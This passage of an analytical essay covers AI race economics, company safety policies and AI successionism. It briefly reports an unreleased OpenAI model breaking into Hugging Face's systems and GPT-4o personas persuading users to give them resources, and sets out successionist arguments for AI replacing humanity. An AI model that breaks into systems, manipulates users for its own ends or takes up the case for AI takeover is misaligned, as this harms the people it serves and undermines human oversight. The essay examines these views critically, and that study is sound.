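| Dilemma | 0.33 to 0.78 | Careful | Unsafe |
| Compliance | above 0.78 | Careful | Careful |

At *p* = 0.5, for example, two careful developers split the prize and get 0.5 each. If only one is careful, the unsafe one gets 0.75 and the careful one gets nothing. If both are unsafe, each gets 0.375. Each developer therefore does better by being unsafe whatever its rival does, but both get less than if they had both been careful.

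At *p* = 0.7, an unsafe developer gets only 0.45 against a careful rival, so two careful developers have no reason to change. But against an unsafe rival, a careful developer still gets nothing, while an unsafe one gets 0.225. In Askell and colleagues' terms, a developer would need to be about 82% sure that its rival was careful before it had reason to be careful itself. Nobody gains by being the first to cut corners, but unsafe behaviour still spreads because developers fear that their rivals will be unsafe.

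Han and colleagues conclude that regulation helps only in the dilemma zone. In the compliance zone developers are already careful, and in the innovation zone forcing them to slow down would lower their returns. Copying the opponent's last move doesn't shift either boundary between the zones, because a careful developer has already fallen behind by the time it can retaliate.

### Which assumptions matter most

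The fastest developer wins the whole prize, even if it is only slightly faster. As a result, a smaller speed advantage widens the dilemma zone, whose width is 2/(3*k*). With *k* = 1.1, the zone runs from about 0.09 to 0.70. If a 10% lead brought only a slightly larger share of the market, a developer would have much less reason to risk everything for it.

The model also assumes that when an unsafe developer has a disaster, the prize money it would have won disappears instead of going to its rival. If a surviving rival always took over the loser's share, and disasters struck independently, the dilemma zone for *k* = 1.5 would shrink to between about 0.58 and 0.59. Being careful would then be profitable partly because careful companies outlast careless ones. The original assumption fits a disaster that ruins the whole market, for example by provoking a ban, but it is much too pessimistic for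 a failure that sends one company's customers to another.

Judging the race by whether it is better for the developers also leaves out everyone else. Han and colleagues found the same zones when a disaster harms the other racers too, but they still measured welfare as the average return of those in the race. At *p* = 0.2 with *k* = 1.5, each unsafe developer gets 0.6 instead of 0.5, which puts the race in the innovation zone. Harm to outsiders of a third of the prize per disaster, counted in the same way, would cancel that gain.

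The length of the race also matters. When the prize is so distant that it is worth less than the benefits of each round, speed matters less, and a developer loses a steady income if there is a disaster. In Han and colleagues' simulations with *p* = 0.6, unsafe developers dominated short races, while careful and reciprocating ones took over in long races. In some long races, developers were so careful that they reduced their own returns.

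The model shows that companies can all be worse off for racing even if each correctly judges the risk to itself. It does not establish that today's AI companies are in this dilemma. At *k* = 1.5, the dilemma begins only when a company faces about a one-in-three chance of losing everything, and few managers would accept that their own odds were so bad.

### When customers pay for safety

Profit can also favour safety, because customers who suffer from accidents will pay to have fewer of them. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models one provider of a language model and several competing firms that buy access to it. In one example, the buyers are travel agencies that use a customer-service chatbot to lower their costs. Occasionally the chatbot does something harmful, such as giving unqualified legal advice about a cancelled booking, and the agency loses reputation or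 faces penalties.

The provider pays nothing for these accidents. It first decides how much safety training to give the model, then bargains with each agency over a fee. The agencies can add their own safety training before they compete for customers. More training reduces accidents, with diminishing returns. A safer model is worth more to an agency, so the provider can charge more for it and still has a reason to prevent accidents.

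Competition generally makes the agencies spend more on safety than would maximise the industry's total profit. An agency with fewer accidents has lower costs and can take business from the others. Part of this gain comes from the other agencies' losses, but the agency counts all of it when deciding how much to spend on safety. This is nearly the reverse of a race to the bottom, and it happens because accidents are expensive for the agency that has them.

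But the provider may spend too little. Suppose that extra training would cost it $6 million and save each of ten agencies $1 million. The companies together would gain $4 million. But if bargaining gives the provider half of any savings, it would earn only $5 million from the training, so it doesn't do it. The agencies would collectively be willing to pay the missing $1 million, but each negotiates its fee separately. This problem can shrink when the provider has enough customers, because the same training serves all of them. The provider may then do so much training that the agencies do none of their own.

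Tsoy uses the model to compare three kinds of policy.

| Policy | Effect on safety spending | Effect on profits and cost |
|---|---|---|
| Audits against a minimum standard | Never lowers the total; raises it if the standard is demanding enough | A moderate standard can raise profits, but a strict one may drive buyers or the provider away |
| Fines for accidents | Raises it | Lowers profits and may slow adoption |
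| Subsidies for safety work | Raises it if they go to the right party | Raises profits but needs public money |

Who should receive a subsidy depends on who does the last bit of safety work. If the agencies are still adding training of their own, subsidising them raises the total amount of safety work. If the provider does all of it, the subsidy should go to the provider. Tsoy assumes that auditors enforce the standard perfectly, which is optimistic given how hard AI systems are to test.

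In this model, harm to people outside the contract affects an agency's decisions only if it also costs the agency something. If the chatbot's bad advice injures a stranger who never finds out where the advice came from, the agency loses nothing and won't pay the provider to prevent it. The agency will also buy a less safe system whenever the extra accidents cost it less than the extra fee for a safer one. A fine can correct this by making the agency pay for a stranger's loss, but only if somebody detects the accident and traces it to the agency.

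Tsoy's main measure of welfare doesn't directly count harm to consumers from accidents either, though an extension does. The model excludes catastrophic risks. It also assumes that safety spending never makes the product less useful, so the efficiency gap hardly arises. The model has only one provider, so its favourable findings about competition apply to the agencies, and it can't show what happens when two providers race to release an AI model.

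### Releasing too soon, or letting a rival go first

*AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026), a working paper from the Toulouse School of Economics, models competition between two developers, each with a new AI product that may be unsafe. A firm can release its product immediately, which reveals for certain whether it is safe, or spend the first period testing it and then decide whether to release it. A firm that releases an unsafe product pays for part of the damage and withdraws the product. A firm that releases a safe product first keeps more than half the market when its rival enters.

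A hypothetical example shows how this can go wrong. Suppose that a safe product earns a firm 1 per period if it has the market to itself, that an unsafe one costs the firm 2, and that 40% of such products are unsafe. A firm that releases immediately then loses 0.2 on average in the first period (0.6 − 0.8). Suppose also that tests catch every unsafe product, that the two firms' products are either both safe or both unsafe, and that the first firm to release keeps 90% of the market.

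| | Rival waits | Rival releases now |
|---|---|---|
| **Firm waits** | 0.30 | 0.06 |
| **Firm releases now** | 0.34 | 0.20 |

If both firms wait, each has a 60% chance of getting half the market, for an expected payoff of 0.30. But a firm that releases alone gets 0.34, because 90% of the later market more than makes up for the early loss. Both therefore release immediately and get 0.20 each, even though they would have learned everything they needed to know by waiting one period.

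If the first firm to release kept only 70% of the market, releasing alone would bring it 0.22, so neither firm would want to move first. But a firm that expected its rival to release would also release, since waiting while its rival released would bring only 0.18. Choi and colleagues call this a race driven by the fear of missing out. A smaller first-mover advantage is enough to cause it, but each firm has to believe that the other is about to release.

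Firms are more likely to race when their products are similar. If one firm's product is safe, its competitor's probably is too, so the firm can expect competition later and has more to gain from an early lead. Choi and colleagues think this matters for AI because many AI products are built on a few similar models.

Similarity between competing firms' products can also discourage early release. If testing is unreliable, a firm can learn about the safety of its own product by watching what happens when a rival releases a similar one. Each firm may then wait for the other to take the risk, and fewer release early than would be best for their joint profits. As the probability that the product is unsafe rises, firms go from racing to waiting for each other, and finally to a point where none would release early anyway.

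Choi and colleagues also calculate how much of the damage a firm should be liable for. If a safe product gives consumers a benefit of *C* for each unit of profit, and an unsafe one does damage *D* to society, the firm's liability should be *D*/(1 + *C*). With *C* = 2 and *D* = 6, the firm should be liable for 2. Full liability of 6 would make it too cautious, because it gets only a third of the total benefit from a safe product.

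But liability is set at 2 in the example above, and both firms still released too early. The right liability aligns the two firms' joint interests with society's, but it doesn't stop them from racing each other. Stopping the race would take a smaller first-mover advantage or less similar products, and governments have few ways to bring about either. Choi and colleagues therefore see a case for direct rules on risky releases, such as the EU's AI Act. Their model assumes that a firm can withdraw a dangerous product before it does further harm. If firms couldn't do this, waiting would be worth more to society than the example suggests.

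### What companies have done

Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) describe these pressures as an obstacle to managing risk in the *International AI Safety Report*, which drew on an advisory panel with nominees from more than 30 countries. They write that companies that delay a release for more testing risk losing market share to less cautious competitors. Many harms fall on third parties, and it is unclear how far existing liability law covers them. Governments face a similar problem if they think other countries are not taking comparable precautions. The report mostly describes what companies "may" face, and it does not measure how much safety work competition has prevented.

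Companies also take precautions that no law requires. In 2025, twelve companies published or updated safety frameworks, which set out what they will do if a model becomes dangerously capable. Several added safeguards that year because they couldn't rule out that a new model was that capable. But Bengio and colleagues cite a study that found companies had kept earlier voluntary commitments unevenly, and outsiders have rarely checked whether companies follow their frameworks.

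Some precautions delay releases and require more computing. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published in November, OpenAI reported that it had paused internal training and held back a model, GPT-6.1 Astra, to meet its safety standards, and acknowledged that its requirements slow down releases. According to Constantin's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026), the company's new monitoring adds about 20% in computing overhead. These measures followed an incident in July in which an unreleased OpenAI model broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. A company that tightens its rules after a public failure behaves much like Tsoy's travel agencies, which spend on safety because accidents cost them money. The timing also suggests that OpenAI was under less pressure to tighten its rules before the breach.

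Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, argues that rivals can push each other towards better safety. He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's responsible practices attracted them. He says those companies then almost always become more interested in the practice. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz quotes this account and likes the mechanism. But he objects that Anthropic is also racing to build superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, and so leads others to join that race. He adds that a company could set a good example from second place.

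Amodei also says that Anthropic has given up revenue and parts of its lead for safety. His examples, which Mowshowitz discusses in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, include delaying a model called Mythos and filtering questions about biology very strictly. Mowshowitz agrees that these were sacrifices, though he thinks other considerations left the company little choice in several cases. Such evidence is generally hard to interpret because outsiders can sometimes see what a company gave up, but they rarely know what it would have done without pressure from customers, officials or its own staff.

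### Promises that depend on rivals

Two leading companies have written their competitors into their safety policies. In April 2025, OpenAI announced that it might adjust its requirements if another leading developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It attached four conditions:

- it would first confirm that the risks had really changed
- it would publicly acknowledge the adjustment
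- it would check that the adjustment did not meaningfully raise the overall risk of severe harm
- it would still keep its safeguards at a more protective level

Critics singled out the clause at the time, Fortune (2025) reported. In August 2026, OpenAI was rewriting the whole framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). OpenAI's *Path to Astra* shows that the company was still using the framework in September to classify a new model.

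Anthropic's change went further. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) described a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless the company's safeguards kept the risk acceptable. That commitment didn't depend on what anyone else did, but Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026. One executive explained that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", Semafor reported. According to the same article, the chief executives of Anthropic and Google DeepMind had recently suggested that no single company could slow down without help from regulators.

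Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version in force since July, separates what the company will do regardless of others from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic says it does this because of a collective action problem. If one developer paused while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic says this has not happened yet but is likely enough to prepare for.

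Three of its commitments depend on competitors:

- If Anthropic has clear evidence that it is well ahead with a highly capable model, it will delay development as needed until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained.
- If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument, it will at least match their overall level of protection, and delay until it does.
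- If one competitor adopts a clearly better precaution that Anthropic could copy at a similar cost, it will make a significant effort to match it, though not necessarily by delaying.

OpenAI's clause allows weaker requirements when a rival is careless. Anthropic promises more caution when its rivals are careful or far behind, and says it may also pause in other circumstances. In Askell and colleagues' terms, a promise to match careful rivals could build trust, since a rival that invests in safety has less reason to fear that Anthropic will take advantage. But Anthropic's old commitment gave rivals even more of this reassurance, because it applied whatever they did.

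These texts are good evidence that the companies think about safety in the way the race models describe, because a company that expected precautions to pay for themselves would have little reason to make them depend on its competitors. The texts don't show that either company has lowered a safeguard because of a rival, that it would have kept an unconditional promise under pressure, or that racing is unavoidable. They also don't establish motive, since a company that wants to move quickly for profit can write the same clause and give the same explanation as one that sincerely fears leaving the field to careless rivals.

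Outsiders could see OpenAI use its clause if the company kept its promise to announce any adjustment. Anthropic's commitments are harder to check, because they depend on what its competitors are building and how well they protect it. Anthropic expects that it often won't have enough information to tell whether one of its scenarios applies, and will have to use its own judgement.

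## Why would anyone share the values of an unsafe system?

A company that cuts corners to keep up with a rival still regards anything its systems divert as a loss, but other people may welcome the diversion. Someone who shares the values of a particular system has a reason to choose that system and perhaps no other. Christiano's Arbital essay also mentions people who value the growth of intelligence or complexity for its own sake. They have some reason to favour almost any powerful system, whatever its goals.

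### Putting a weight on diverted output

Christiano did not build this motive into his model, but one extra number is enough to add it. Let *v* be the value that the user puts on a unit of diverted output, compared with a unit that she keeps. A system is then worth this much to her:

*e* × (*s* + *v* × (1 − *s*))

If *v* is 0, she cares only about what she keeps, and the formula goes back to *e* × *s*. If *v* is negative, she dislikes what the system does with the rest. For the three systems from before, the formula gives:

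| Weight on diverted output (*v*) | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.25 |
| 0 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| 0.4 | 0.7 | 0.88 | 0.7 |
| 1 | 0.7 | 1 | 1 |

The user prefers C to A once *v* exceeds 0.4. At *v* = 1, she doesn't mind where the output goes, so she chooses on efficiency alone. C is then effectively perfectly safe for her. Any danger is to other people, whose own *v* for the same output may be negative.

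The threshold of 0.4 depends on how efficient the safe system is. If engineers raised A's efficiency to 0.9, the user would need a *v* above 0.8 to prefer C. If A's efficiency were 0.55, a *v* just above 0.1 would be enough. So when the efficiency gap is large, even weak sympathy can lead the user to choose C.

B and C are equally efficient, so the user prefers C to B only if *v* exceeds 1. In that case she cares more about the system's goals than her own, and she would choose C even over a perfectly efficient and perfectly safe system. With *v* at 1.5, for example, C is worth 1.25 to her and the perfect system only 1. A good technical solution removes most people's reason to choose an unsafe system, but not hers. She could tell the safe system to pursue C's goals, but that wouldn't satisfy her if she values an AI that acts on goals of its own.

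### Overlapping aims and attachment

People can share some of a system's values without any view about the future of humanity. Suppose a mining firm uses an AI system whose training left it with the goal of extracting as much ore as possible. This example fits Christiano's description of AIs with task-specific goals, though it isn't his. The system runs the mine well, but it also spends the firm's money on opening seams that will never be profitable. The directors like being the country's biggest producer, so they put a *v* of 0.5 on this extra digging. C is then worth 0.75 to them, more than A's 0.7.

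Profitable ore already counts towards *s*, so *v* covers only what the directors want for other reasons. The first unprofitable seam might flatter them, but *v* would probably fall as the digging went on, because enough of these seams might bankrupt the firm. People living next to the mine might have a negative *v* from the start.

Users can also grow attached to one model. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o in ChatGPT in August 2025, users campaigned to keep it, and OpenAI soon restored it for paying subscribers. Many probably missed its style or companionship, which is a private return. But anyone who wanted the model to continue for its own sake also had a positive *v*. These reasons are hard to separate. Flattery may strengthen both, since Cheng and colleagues found that people trust a flattering chatbot more.

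Jan Kulveit's *The Memetics of AI Successionism*, an essay on why people come to accept the replacement of humanity by AI, reports more extreme cases, in which some GPT-4o personas (characters the model takes on in conversation) have already persuaded people to give them resources and campaign for AI rights. He thinks that personas which claim to be conscious or trigger people's protective instincts tend to spread where nobody moderates them. If he is right, a user's *v* depends partly on the system she is judging. This can happen even if she understands what the system is, because people can know that a chatbot doesn't care about them and still feel that it does.

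Attachment of this kind could grow into support for replacing people with AI. A commenter on *Alignment and succession*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, calls it crazy to want to replace everyone with copies of an early Claude model, but can imagine a time when people find their own "Claude 17" compassionate, intelligent and poetic.

Concern for an AI system's welfare could also lead someone to accept less safety. Bradley and Saad (2024), in *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment*, argue that if developers create AI systems that merit moral consideration, it will be extremely hard to avoid both mistreating them and leaving them dangerously unaligned. A user persuaded of this might choose a less constrained system as the lesser wrong, even if she did not want it to take over.

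### AI successionism

AI successionism is the view that AI should, or may rightly, take humanity's place. One prominent defender is Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards by trial and error. In an interview on the Dwarkesh Podcast, he gave a four-step argument that succession is inevitable:

- No government or organisation gives humanity a single view of how to run the world.
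- Researchers will eventually work out how intelligence works.
- They won't stop at human-level intelligence.
- Over time, the most intelligent things around will gain resources and power.

Sutton allows that the successors might be augmented humans, and that some outcomes would be bad. But he encourages people to think positively about the change. He describes designed minds as one of the great stages of the universe, after stars, planets and life, and says that people can choose whether to be proud of them as offspring or horrified by them. He told Jacobin's *Can Humanity Survive AI?* (2024) that humanity's understanding and consciousness "can go on without meat humans". He also thinks it would be unethical to keep powerful AI systems as slaves, according to the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *What is the future of AI alignment?*

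The four steps show at most that succession will happen, and it could still be a disaster. The interviewer, Dwarkesh Patel, accepted all four but still wanted people to steer the result. He also pointed out that calling AIs our offspring isn't reason enough to hand them power, because nobody would be comfortable handing it to a future generation of Nazis. Sutton replied that most people have little influence over such things, that humanity's record is poor, and that it is "kind of aggressive" to insist that the future go one's own way.

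He agreed, however, that any change should be voluntary. This is hard to reconcile with the claim that succession is inevitable, because if nobody can prevent it, it will also happen to people who refuse it.

At a birthday party in 2015, Google co-founder Larry Page called Elon Musk a "specieist" for preferring humans to future digital life, according to a Business Insider story quoted in Scott Alexander's *Should The Future Be Human?* (2024). The word, usually spelled "speciesist", comes from animal ethics and describes someone who gives a being's interests less weight merely because of its species. The story includes little of Page's reasoning.

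Dan Faggella, who runs an AI research and publishing firm, thinks humanity will probably "fade out" after the arrival of artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can do most of what people can, and he wants humanity to leave a "worthy successor". Sutner's *A vision of an AI future that might not include humans* quotes his definition, under which such a being would surpass all of humanity in capability, intelligence and ability to survive, and "subsequently" in moral value. Faggella would presumably give that being a *v* above 1. He has no reason to put the same weight on a system that merely fills a warehouse with unwanted stock. But the word "subsequently" suggests he thinks moral value follows from capability, and if so, almost any sufficiently powerful system would qualify.

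Effective accelerationism, or e/acc, comes closer to valuing intelligence or complexity for its own sake. Its founder, the physicist Guillaume Verdon, has written that it has "no particular allegiance to the biological substrate", as Sigal Samuel reports in Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026). In a passage that Kulveit quotes, Verdon argues that physics favours futures in which matter captures more energy and turns it into entropy, and that people should help this process along. But physics also favours the spread of fire through dry woodland, so a process isn't good just because physics favours it.

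The British philosopher Nick Land had developed a bleaker accelerationism in the 1990s. Science and Culture Today's *“Accelerating” Toward a Post-Human Future, and Loving It* (2026) summarises it unsympathetically, drawing on an essay by the philosopher Vincent Lê. According to this summary, Land argues that death will eventually erase all our beliefs and ideals, so it is narcissistic to treat humans as the centre of reality. He sees capitalism as a process that leads through human extinction to artificial superintelligence, and he doesn't think human values should restrain it. Unlike Faggella, he doesn't require humanity's successor to pass a moral test, so an unsafe system's goals would hardly matter to him.

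### People who want to merge with machines

Many people in the AI industry instead want humans to merge with machines, through brain implants or by uploading their minds to computers. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, wrote in 2017 that people could either be "the biological bootloader for digital intelligence" and then fade away, or work out how to merge with it. (A bootloader is a small program that starts a computer's main system.) The Nation's *The “Merge” With AI Has Already Begun* quotes this essay and a later post in which Altman said that OpenAI wanted to build tools to "augment and elevate people", not entities to replace them.

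Alexander doubts that many people will merge with AI. People have never merged with swords, cars or laptops, and rewiring a whole brain would be far harder than implanting a calculator. He also thinks a merged human would soon perform worse than an AI alone. In chess, teams of grandmasters and computers could beat computers alone for only about ten years after a computer first defeated the world champion.

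In *“AI Successionism” Is Dangerously Misleading*, the philosopher Émile Torres (2026) argues that much of Silicon Valley holds a wider "pro-extinctionist" outlook, and that the people who hold it disagree mainly about who should replace humanity. Successionists want to build autonomous AIs that take over, while the others want the new beings to be transformed versions of themselves. Torres thinks the label "AI successionism" hides how much these two camps have in common.

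Torres acknowledges that someone could want posthumans to exist alongside ordinary people, but considers coexistence implausible because ordinary people would be useless to the posthumans and would use up resources the posthumans wanted. That may be a good prediction, but people don't necessarily want everything their plans would lead to. Torres's examples include Anthropic's Dario Amodei, because he has written that digital minds might help humanity transcend its physical limits. Torres admits that Amodei would probably never say publicly that the species should die out.

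Some people are hard to place in either camp. *Digital Eugenics and the Extinction of Humanity* (Torres, 2025) describes an interview in which the investor Peter Thiel hesitated at length before agreeing that the human race should survive, then said he wanted people to be able to change their whole bodies. In October 2026, Musk wrote that spreading superintelligence to the stars would be "a great success condition for a biological bootloader". According to *Would the Singularity Foment War?* (Torres, 2026), many readers took him to be endorsing replacement, although he had earlier said he created his company Neuralink to help humans merge with AI.

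The two camps should nevertheless choose differently between A, B and C. Someone who plans to live inside a machine needs it to do what she wants. She therefore has a strong reason to care about *s*, and her *v* for an AI with goals of its own may be zero. Torres also says that this group wants an aligned superintelligence. Its members might still take large risks with other people's lives to get one, but their motive would be private return.

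### Does moral worth depend on species?

The main philosophical argument for successionism is that a being's moral worth depends on what it can experience or do, not on its species. If so, an AI that can suffer and enjoy things could matter as much as a person. Barnett adds in *Matthew Barnett's Shortform* that AI systems will probably share many human social and moral concepts, even if they don't share human preferences, because developers train them on human data. He thinks unaligned AIs are likely to be conscious, and he would be happy to bring them into the legal system and give them some control of the future, as people do with their children.

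Successors might also have better lives than ours. At a symposium in New York in September 2025, Faggella described consciousness as a flame that humanity carries, and asked whether we should let AI carry it if AI could take it much further. He suggested that AIs might have forms of bliss that people can't imagine.

Samuel, who was there, asks to whom such a successor would be more valuable. She thinks that nothing has value from a cosmic vantage point, only to someone, and that humans are valuable to themselves. This is a good reply to anyone who ranks species from that vantage point. It is less effective against Barnett, because the lives of conscious AIs would also be valuable to the AIs. Samuel could answer that people may still give their own species some priority, as parents do with their own children.

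A second reply is that consciousness might disappear from the universe, which Alexander thinks would be a loss, perhaps a total one. Consciousness might come with any sufficiently advanced information processing, or only with a few kinds. In humans it seems closely linked to brain waves, and existing AI systems have nothing like them.

Defenders of AI can account for this uncertainty by multiplying the value of an AI's existence by the probability that it is conscious. Suppose an AI has a 50% chance of being conscious and, if it is, its existence would be worth 0.8 of a comparable human one. The expected value is then 0.4, the threshold at which C matches A. But if its existence would be worth twice a human one, a 20% chance gives the same result. The argument therefore depends heavily on the relative value of an AI's existence, which nobody knows how to estimate, and a high enough guess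 can outweigh almost any doubt about consciousness. The value could also be negative, if the successors mostly suffered.

Even a firm answer about consciousness wouldn't settle *v*. In another essay, on when unaligned AI would be morally valuable, Christiano separates the question of whether an AI deserves kind treatment from the question of whether it would be good for the AI to get what it wants. Sympathetic people tend to merge the two, but a conscious AI could deserve kindness and still want to do something worthless with the galaxy.

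The third reply is about consent. Kulveit argues that most people want their children to inherit the future, so succession would need force or trickery. He adds that people alive today have no right to decide this for everyone who might come after them. Alexander imagines advanced aliens who set out to kill humanity and take its resources. The aliens may be conscious and have hopes and dreams, but he thinks even Page would want the humans to win. Alexander concludes that basic rights to life, liberty and property come before any comparison of worth. Yoshua Bengio, another AI pioneer, told Jacobin that people like Page and Sutton were "playing dice with humanity's future", and that he thought this should be a crime.

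The objection from consent does not apply to every form of successionism. If people gradually chose to have fewer children and left the world to AIs they admired, nobody would have forced them. Kulveit accepts that a wiser humanity might one day decide on some kind of handover. He complains that successionists defend this modest claim and then act as if they had shown that the successors we are likely to get would be good.

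### What would make a successor acceptable?

Christiano says he would count an AI as a good successor if he would rather give it control of the world than take a 90% chance of an aligned AI and a 10% chance of extinction. If extinction is worth nothing, the successor's future must be worth at least 90% as much as the future with an aligned AI. For a system that diverts all its output and is as efficient as the aligned one, that means a *v* of about 0.9.

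His guess about unaligned AI in general was much lower. He estimated that its flourishing might recover about 25% of the value people would lose by building it, though he thought further reflection could change this to zero or to more than 90%. With *v* at 0.25, C is worth 0.625, which is still less than A. The comparison is loose because his figure covers the whole future of the universe, while *v* covers one user's choice.

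He also criticised the common intuition that people should be happy for their AI descendants whatever those descendants do. This intuition comes from thinking of AIs as children, but he finds it just as reasonable to compare them to corporations and imagine an automated PepsiCo spreading through the universe, maximising something like profit. Developers could make such a system better than people at seeming human, so that anyone who doubted its worth would look like a moral monster.

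Still, Christiano thinks that some unaligned AIs would be good successors. He starts from the golden rule: if we would want an alien civilisation to treat us kindly, we have some reason to treat one kindly ourselves. If people could simulate evolution until it produced a civilisation much like ours, and check that it would treat others the same way, then handing control to it might be better than a 10% risk of extinction. He calls the plan implausible and parts of the argument "completely insane". He sees a good successor as a fallback and would strongly prefer to build an aligned AI, because that leaves people time to think before they do anything irreversible.

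But the simulated civilisation appeals to us largely because its values would resemble ours, so it is in effect partly aligned. The same is true of the successors Alexander would be more willing to accept, which would be conscious, live as distinct individuals, care about things like art and philosophy, and not take over by force. He doesn't expect such AIs to appear by default. He thinks the work of making successors we could be proud of is the same work that would let us trust them with the decision about humanity's future.

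These conditions make a poor case for choosing C. The system diverts half its output because its developers failed to give it the right goals, and nobody chose the goals it has instead for their worth. A person who wanted a conscious, curious and peaceful successor would have little reason to value what the system did with that half. Only someone who values intelligence or complexity regardless of its purpose, as Verdon and Land seem to, can easily move from successionism to a high *v* for the unsafe systems people are likely to get.

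### Why the view spreads

Kulveit believes that successionism, the view that AI is humanity's rightful heir, is false and dangerous, but he focuses on why it would appeal to people rather than whether it is true. He argues that it relieves painful tensions created by AI. Most people who work on making AI more capable know the arguments that it could be disastrous, but they also want to see themselves as good. Others feel sad that machines may make human achievements irrelevant, or fear ending up on the wrong side of history. Successionism eases these feelings by letting people see those who build AI as heroes and what humans lose as part of progress.

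The ideas that could lead people to share an unsafe system's values are already familiar. People who have learned to reject racism and cruelty to animals can easily see a defence of humanity as another prejudice. The idea that AIs are our children is older than chatbots; the roboticist Hans Moravec called future machines "mind children". Kulveit expects AI systems themselves to spread milder versions of these ideas, such as talk of partnership between humans and machines.

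One commenter objected that the essay psychologises its opponents before answering them, and that someone could write much the same essay about AI safety. Kulveit accepted that more than one example would have been better. The objection is fair, since a comforting belief can be true. But if Kulveit is right about the builders, belief in succession may not explain why some of them took risks. They may have come to believe in it because they were already building AI, and the belief may only make them less likely to stop.

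### How common is it?

The best description of who holds these views is Samuel's account of the invitation-only symposium that Faggella organised at the New York Academy of Sciences. The audience included people from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI, and from think tanks that help shape the US government's AI policy. Samuel could attend only if she named nobody except the keynote speakers.

Brad Carson, a former member of Congress, told the audience that he wanted AI to be a tool for human flourishing. Faggella replied that this was probably the only room in the country where most people disagreed with Carson. Over drinks afterwards, a biologist told Samuel that AI should work out how to merge with humans and then control its own evolution, although not everyone would make it through. A researcher from a major AI company was fine with humans not surviving, because AI systems had learned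 from human text and so the human spirit would live on in them.

Samuel concludes that successionism is "not a fringe view" and is becoming highly influential. In *AI is not your tool or slave. It is your successor*, Shapiro (2026), a former successionist, calls its supporters a growing but still small chorus. Both could be right, since a small group can be influential if its members work in the right places. But these are impressions, and we can't tell from the guest list or the applause what share of AI researchers would accept their own replacement. Some of the guests called themselves transhumanists, and Carson's presence shows that people also came to disagree. Samuel thinks the average person would find the group's answers repugnant, and Faggella's remark to Carson suggests that Faggella expects this too.

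Resignation can also look like approval. Teslo (2026), in *Handing over humanity*, recalls someone at a big AI lab telling her that rule by a benevolent AI was not his preferred outcome, but it was the only one he could see and was better than everyone dying. After three weeks in San Francisco, she had found that many people there considered it one of the better possibilities. A person who thinks like this works on the technology because he believes nobody can stop it, not because he shares the AI's values, and his *v* may be zero or negative. Others in the industry openly reject the idea. Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, wrote in November 2026 that people should not accept a "handover" of society to AI, according to Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow*.

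### From holding the view to acting on it

Some people with these sympathies build AI. Sutton has founded a company called Oak Lab with a former student, according to Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*, and Barnett writes that he co-founded an AI startup. This doesn't show that either of them has made a system less safe because of his beliefs about succession. Sutton's clearest practical recommendation is political. In *The future of AI* (Sutton, 2026), the abstract of a talk he gave that February, he urges people to avoid centralised control based on fear or safety. This bears more on whether people can agree on rules than on which system anyone should use.

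People's choices are weak evidence of the motive, because private gain usually explains them too. A user who picks B over A may have a *v* of zero, since B leaves her better off anyway. If she picks C over A, either her *v* is above 0.4 or she has misjudged how safe C is. Garry Tan, the head of the startup accelerator Y Combinator, put "e/acc" in his social media profile and invested in Verdon's company, but an investor who had never heard of e/acc might have invested too.

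The campaign for GPT-4o is closer to a real test, because users made an effort to keep a particular model when newer ones were available. Researchers could have surveyed them on whether they would pay to keep it running even if they could never talk to it again. Anyone who said yes would value the model for more than their own use of it.

For developers, the equivalent would be someone who removed a safeguard because it stopped an AI from pursuing its own ends, even though the safeguard cost the company nothing. One such developer could matter more than thousands of users, since she would help decide how safe their system was. The researcher who told Samuel that he was fine with human extinction may have this kind of influence. He may also do careful safety work, because someone can accept an outcome and still try to prevent it.

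## Why would anyone pay others to use an unsafe system?

People who value what an unsafe system does with its diverted output can pay others to use it instead of using it themselves. Christiano mentions this motive in one sentence of his Arbital essay, where the user trades with "someone or something" that shares the system's values and will subsidise its use. He doesn't quantify it. The calculations below extend his linear model and are not his.

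### What each side gains

Suppose a user has no interest in the system's goals and would otherwise choose system A. She keeps 0.7 with A and 0.5 with C, so she needs a payment of at least 0.2 to switch. C also diverts 0.5. A payer who values a unit of diverted output as much as a unit of money would pay up to 0.5 for that. Any price between 0.2 and 0.5 benefits both of them. At 0.3, the user ends up with 0.8 and the payer gains 0.2.

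Some payers will care less. Let *u* be the value that the payer puts on a unit of diverted output. If the safe system has *s* = 1 and efficiency *a*, some price suits both sides when

*e* × (*s* + *u* × (1 − *s*)) > *a*

The left side is the formula for shared values, with the payer's weight in place of the user's. The threshold is also the same, so *u* has to exceed 0.4 before C can replace A. If the user dislikes what the system does, the payer has to make up for that as well. If the user's *v* is −0.5, for example, the payer's *u* has to exceed 0.9.

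When *u* is 1, the condition becomes *e* > *a*, which doesn't depend on safety. For example, a system D with *e* = 1 and *s* = 0 leaves its user with nothing, so nobody would choose it for her own profit. But A's user needs only 0.7 to give up A, and D diverts a whole unit, so the payer can still offer her enough to switch.

The more efficient the safe system A is, the more the payer must offer its user to switch to C. If A's efficiency were 0.9, she would want 0.4. If A were as efficient as C, she would want the full 0.5, and the payer would gain nothing. He would also gain nothing by paying B's users to switch, although B is only partly safe. A user would want 0.3 to give up B for C, and because B already diverts 0.2, the switch would bring the payer only another 0.3.

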